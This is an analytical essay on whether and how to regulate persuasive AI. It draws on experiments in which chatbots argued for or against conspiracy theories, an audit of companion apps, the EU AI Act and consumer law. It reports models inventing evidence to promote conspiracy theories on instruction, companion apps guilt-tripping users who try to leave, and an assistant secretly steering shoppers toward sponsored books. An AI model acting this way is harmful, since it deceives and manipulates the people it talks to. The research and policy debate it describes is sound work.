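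A harder problem is that the people who would gain most from an argument may be the least willing to hear it. The vaccine sceptics whose belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell after they debated Claude were paid to take part. If people had to sign up before a health service could challenge their beliefs about vaccines, the service would mostly reach those who already doubted the conspiracy theories. It could openly advertise the chatbot and invite sceptics to test it, which some would probably enjoy, but others would refuse and go on believing something that could harm them.

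## Should some persuasive tactics be limited or banned?

Banning a persuasive tactic makes most sense when it can harm people even if they know they are talking to an AI. Telling a chatbot to invent evidence and having a companion app pressure people who try to leave both fit this description fairly well. A general ban on manipulation would be harder to enforce, and a ban on personalised arguments would probably change little.

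### Invented evidence

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (earlier titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*), tested whether AI is better at spreading conspiracy theories or refuting them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

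| Model | Instruction about evidence | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | −25.3 |
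| Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them, but refuting them produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people's beliefs moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

People also didn't lose trust in AI after it misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI had promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it had refuted one. This gap is small and inconsistent. When Costello and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, trust was slightly higher after the AI had argued against the theory.

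All participants were warned that they were talking to an AI that might be inaccurate, so the experiments can't show whether the warning helped. It didn't prevent large effects. A notice that the chatbot had been instructed to promote the theory might have worked better.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people taking a quiz for money a similarly vague warning that their chat partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a paid human argued for it. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so these figures overstate how often either persuader misled them.

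#### What an accuracy instruction does

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but it remained roughly as good at refuting them. Among the checkable claims it made in favour of the theories, the share that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

In 14.8% of the conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. It often started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. Without them, the average rise would have been about 7.8 points instead of 4.6. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from the model not following instructions, and the rest from its arguments becoming less convincing.

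Costello and colleagues didn't preregister this experiment separately, and they compared its participants with an earlier sample that was about 11 years older on average. Differences between the samples could explain part of the reduction, though probably not most of it.

An AI can mislead people with true statements, so accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, belief in the theories still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

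Developers can build such a limit into the model. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average in that group.

Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, after the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief in the theory to 5.8 points below its original level. A regulator could require a company whose chatbot had misled people to send them a correction, but many customers would ignore an email, whereas participants had to complete the corrective conversation.

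### Pressure to stay

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn more when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when someone says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

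On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that it would suffer if left alone. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so they are avoidable.

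The audit used simulated users, so it doesn't measure how often real people receive such replies. In three real-world datasets, mostly from other services, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. If the five apps had similar rates, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

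After saying they wanted to leave, people who got a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 more and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics produced between 0.9 and 1.6 extra messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people carried on, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of those who replied, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one person who offered to come back after 8 p.m. when the chatbot "grabbed" them by the arm.

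Identity disclosure can't solve this problem, because these people already knew they were talking to an AI. A notice that the app is designed to keep people talking might help, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test one. The measured harm was tiny, a loss of 80 seconds, but the experiment can't show what happens to someone who hears these pleas every night for a year.

Competition is unlikely to eliminate the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Needy and controlling replies made them more likely to say they would quit the app. The "one more thing" reply did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

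### What does the EU AI Act ban?

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI practices since February 2025. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines that month on how it interprets the bans (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation. An authority has to show four things, with a plausible causal link between them:

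1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques were meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must have appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

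The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can break the rule without anyone intending the manipulation, for example if it learned to manipulate from its training data. Carroll and colleagues' concerns matter most in these cases, and disclosure helps least.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission thinks temporary problems such as heavy debt can count as a specific situation. Loneliness doesn't count, because it can affect anyone, so a companion app that exploits lonely adults could be prohibited only under the first ban.

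#### The shopping assistant that hides its aim

Suppose a real shop used the assistant from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which secretly promoted sponsored books.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Would the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, because it hid its aim and talked down the other books |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably, because sponsored choices rose from 26.8% to 61.2% |
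| Significant harm | Probably not, because the books cost $7.40 on average |

The shop could dispute the third element. The warning and label had at most a modest effect on what people chose, so hiding the sponsorship can't explain most of the distortion. But an authority could reply that the slanted descriptions were themselves manipulative. On the European Commission's reading, a technique that people know about can still be illegal if they can't control or resist its effect.

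Significant harm is the hardest element to show. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects, but it also expects the effect on each person to be material. If a million people used the assistant, about 344,000 more of them would choose a sponsored book than if they had used a neutral chatbot. The extra sales would total about $2.5 million, but no buyer would lose more than the price of a book.

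The answer would change if the assistant sold something more expensive. Pushing risky investments could cause significant financial harm, and targeting costly loans at people in debt could also break the second ban.

The harm requirement excludes much of the persuasion that worries people. For example, the Commission considers it legal for a companion app to use humanlike design to make people more engaged, if this isn't likely to cause unhealthy dependency or other serious harm. A chatbot that guilt-trips users when they say goodbye would therefore probably be legal unless it contributed to that kind of harm. A campaign chatbot that changes someone's mind about taxes is even harder to bring under the ban, because the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic.

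Such a high threshold makes sense because companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threshold also protects some useful persuasion. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use even subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is much larger.

### Consumer law

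The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the bookshop case better. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't, and it doesn't require significant harm. A company can break the rule by presenting true information misleadingly.

The directive also lists practices that are always illegal, including showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A court might treat a chatbot's recommendations as search results, but even if it didn't, hiding the sponsorship could still be a misleading omission. The directive wouldn't affect a political campaign, because it only covers business.

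On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The act would keep the substance of the existing rules, apply directly in every member state and add nearly 20 obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would blacklist "dark patterns", designs that trick or push people into decisions, and require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026).

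The European Parliament and the Council haven't taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act yet, so its text could change a lot. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the Act would protect consumers well enough from AI agents. A ban written for misleading buttons may not clearly cover a chatbot that gives one book a glowing description and another a dull one.

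The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the goodbye tactics match the agency's description of dark patterns.

### Rules on emotional manipulation and children

China's internet regulator has gone further than most in naming specific tactics. Its proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities would ban emotional manipulation, require companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and require a guardian's consent before a company offers emotional companionship to a child. The rule on leaving targets almost exactly the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found, and companies can understand it without defining manipulation.

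American states have mostly avoided banning tactics that keep people talking. An early version of California's companion chatbot law would have required companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can make an app addictive, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law concentrates on disclosure, responses to suicidal users and sexual material shown to children. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

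The case for banning tactics is stronger for children, because disclosure and consent both rely on the user's judgment, which can be hard for a ten-year-old to exercise when a favourite character says it will be lonely. The European Commission likewise thinks that AI with simulated emotions can exploit children in ways that foster unhealthy attachment, and that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

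### Developers' own limits

AI companies also restrict persuasion, mainly through their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from using its services for political campaigning and lobbying, and from manipulating or deceiving people. Anthropic had relaxed its own policy the month before, replacing a broad ban on campaign content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters.

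Developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks treat persuasion differently. OpenAI once tracked it as a category of risk, and rated GPT-4o a medium risk for political persuasion (Kong, 2025, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*). In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm.

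A threshold for severe harm wouldn't stop a chatbot from selling books dishonestly, so usage policies matter more for everyday persuasion. But a policy works only if the company enforces it or the model refuses. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations when told to promote conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.2 complied in 21%. Newer models may behave differently, and a company can change its policy whenever it likes. Public rules would at least apply to every developer.

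### Should personalised or adaptive persuasion be limited?

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg warned in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) that AI agents could watch how someone reacts during a conversation and keep adjusting their tactics until one works. He has called for regulators to stop agents from forming these feedback loops. Others would limit how agents use personal data to tailor arguments.

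Banning chatbots from tailoring messages to individuals would probably do little to reduce persuasion, because tailoring added little persuasive effect in either Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments or the Reddit experiment. People may still have good privacy reasons to object to a chatbot that infers their religion before selling them something.

These findings don't fully answer Rosenberg, because the experiments mostly used text and basic facts about people. An agent that detects a tremble in someone's voice and changes its approach might be more effective, and none of these studies tested one. But a rule against "real-time adaptive influence" could make it illegal for a sales chatbot to answer a customer's objection, because every useful conversation involves adapting to the other person.

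A narrower rule could forbid agents from using detected emotions to choose when or how to sell something. The European Commission already describes it as manipulation to secretly read people's emotions and offer them higher prices at a weak moment, but Article 5 bans this only if significant harm is likely. Dropping that condition for this one practice would extend the ban without affecting ordinary conversation. It would be a precaution, though, since there is little evidence yet of how well the practice works.

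If the aim is to make AI less persuasive, regulators might do better to restrict persuasion training than tailored messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training models to persuade worked much better than tailoring their messages to each person. But such a rule would also stop a health service from training a chatbot to help people quit smoking, and it would be hard to enforce against anyone who retrains a freely available model in private.

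### Should persuasive AI have to be accurate?

A rule requiring AI agents to be accurate has better evidence behind it. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring accuracy weakened harmful persuasion far more than helpful persuasion. Regulators would want that effect, and nobody has yet shown it for disclosure. The rule would also remove an incentive to sacrifice accuracy, since the methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate.

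The obvious objection to banning false claims is that someone has to decide what is true. Of the theories that participants named, an automated fact-check rated 91% false, 2% true, and the rest in between. The claim that the moon landing was faked is easy to judge, but participants also named the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which serious people still debate. An official who could penalize false claims by chatbots would have to rule on both, and would be tempted to go easier on claims that helped the government. In the United States, a ban on false political claims would also be much harder to defend under the Constitution than a disclosure rule.

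Regulators could avoid most of these rulings by looking at what the operator told the AI to do. The researchers' instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. A law could forbid that instruction and require operators to tell their persuasive agents to be accurate. Operators would also have to keep a record of their instructions, which an inspector could check without deciding where a virus came from. Operators who meant to deceive people could falsify their records, but they would then risk punishment for that too.

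A stricter version would make companies liable for each false statement their agents make. This suits product claims, where courts already decide whether a seller misled a customer about a price or an ingredient, but it suits politics much less. Language models sometimes produce false statements that nobody intended, and a small charity might give up its chatbot if any error could lead to a fine.

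### Can regulators recognise a manipulative tactic?

A general rule against manipulation would require inspectors to agree on which messages are manipulative, a judgment researchers find difficult. Smith and colleagues had trouble detecting tactics from text alone. Kong found no collection of examples that people had labelled as either rational persuasion or manipulation, so developers had no standard way to test a detector. A company that can't predict how an inspector will read its chatbot's messages may avoid emotional language even where it is appropriate, such as when a charity needs to describe a hungry child.

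A specific tactic in a specific situation is much easier to recognise. In the audit of companion apps, two readers classified the replies to goodbyes, and their agreement scores were at least 0.91 for every app, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could repeat the audit cheaply with simulated users, without seeing the app's code or anyone's private messages. Restricting the tactic would also sacrifice little benefit, because people who stayed longer didn't do so out of enjoyment.

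Even this narrow rule would need an exception, because some people who say goodbye to a companion chatbot are thinking of suicide. If the chatbot detects signs of this, it should try to keep them talking and direct them to help.
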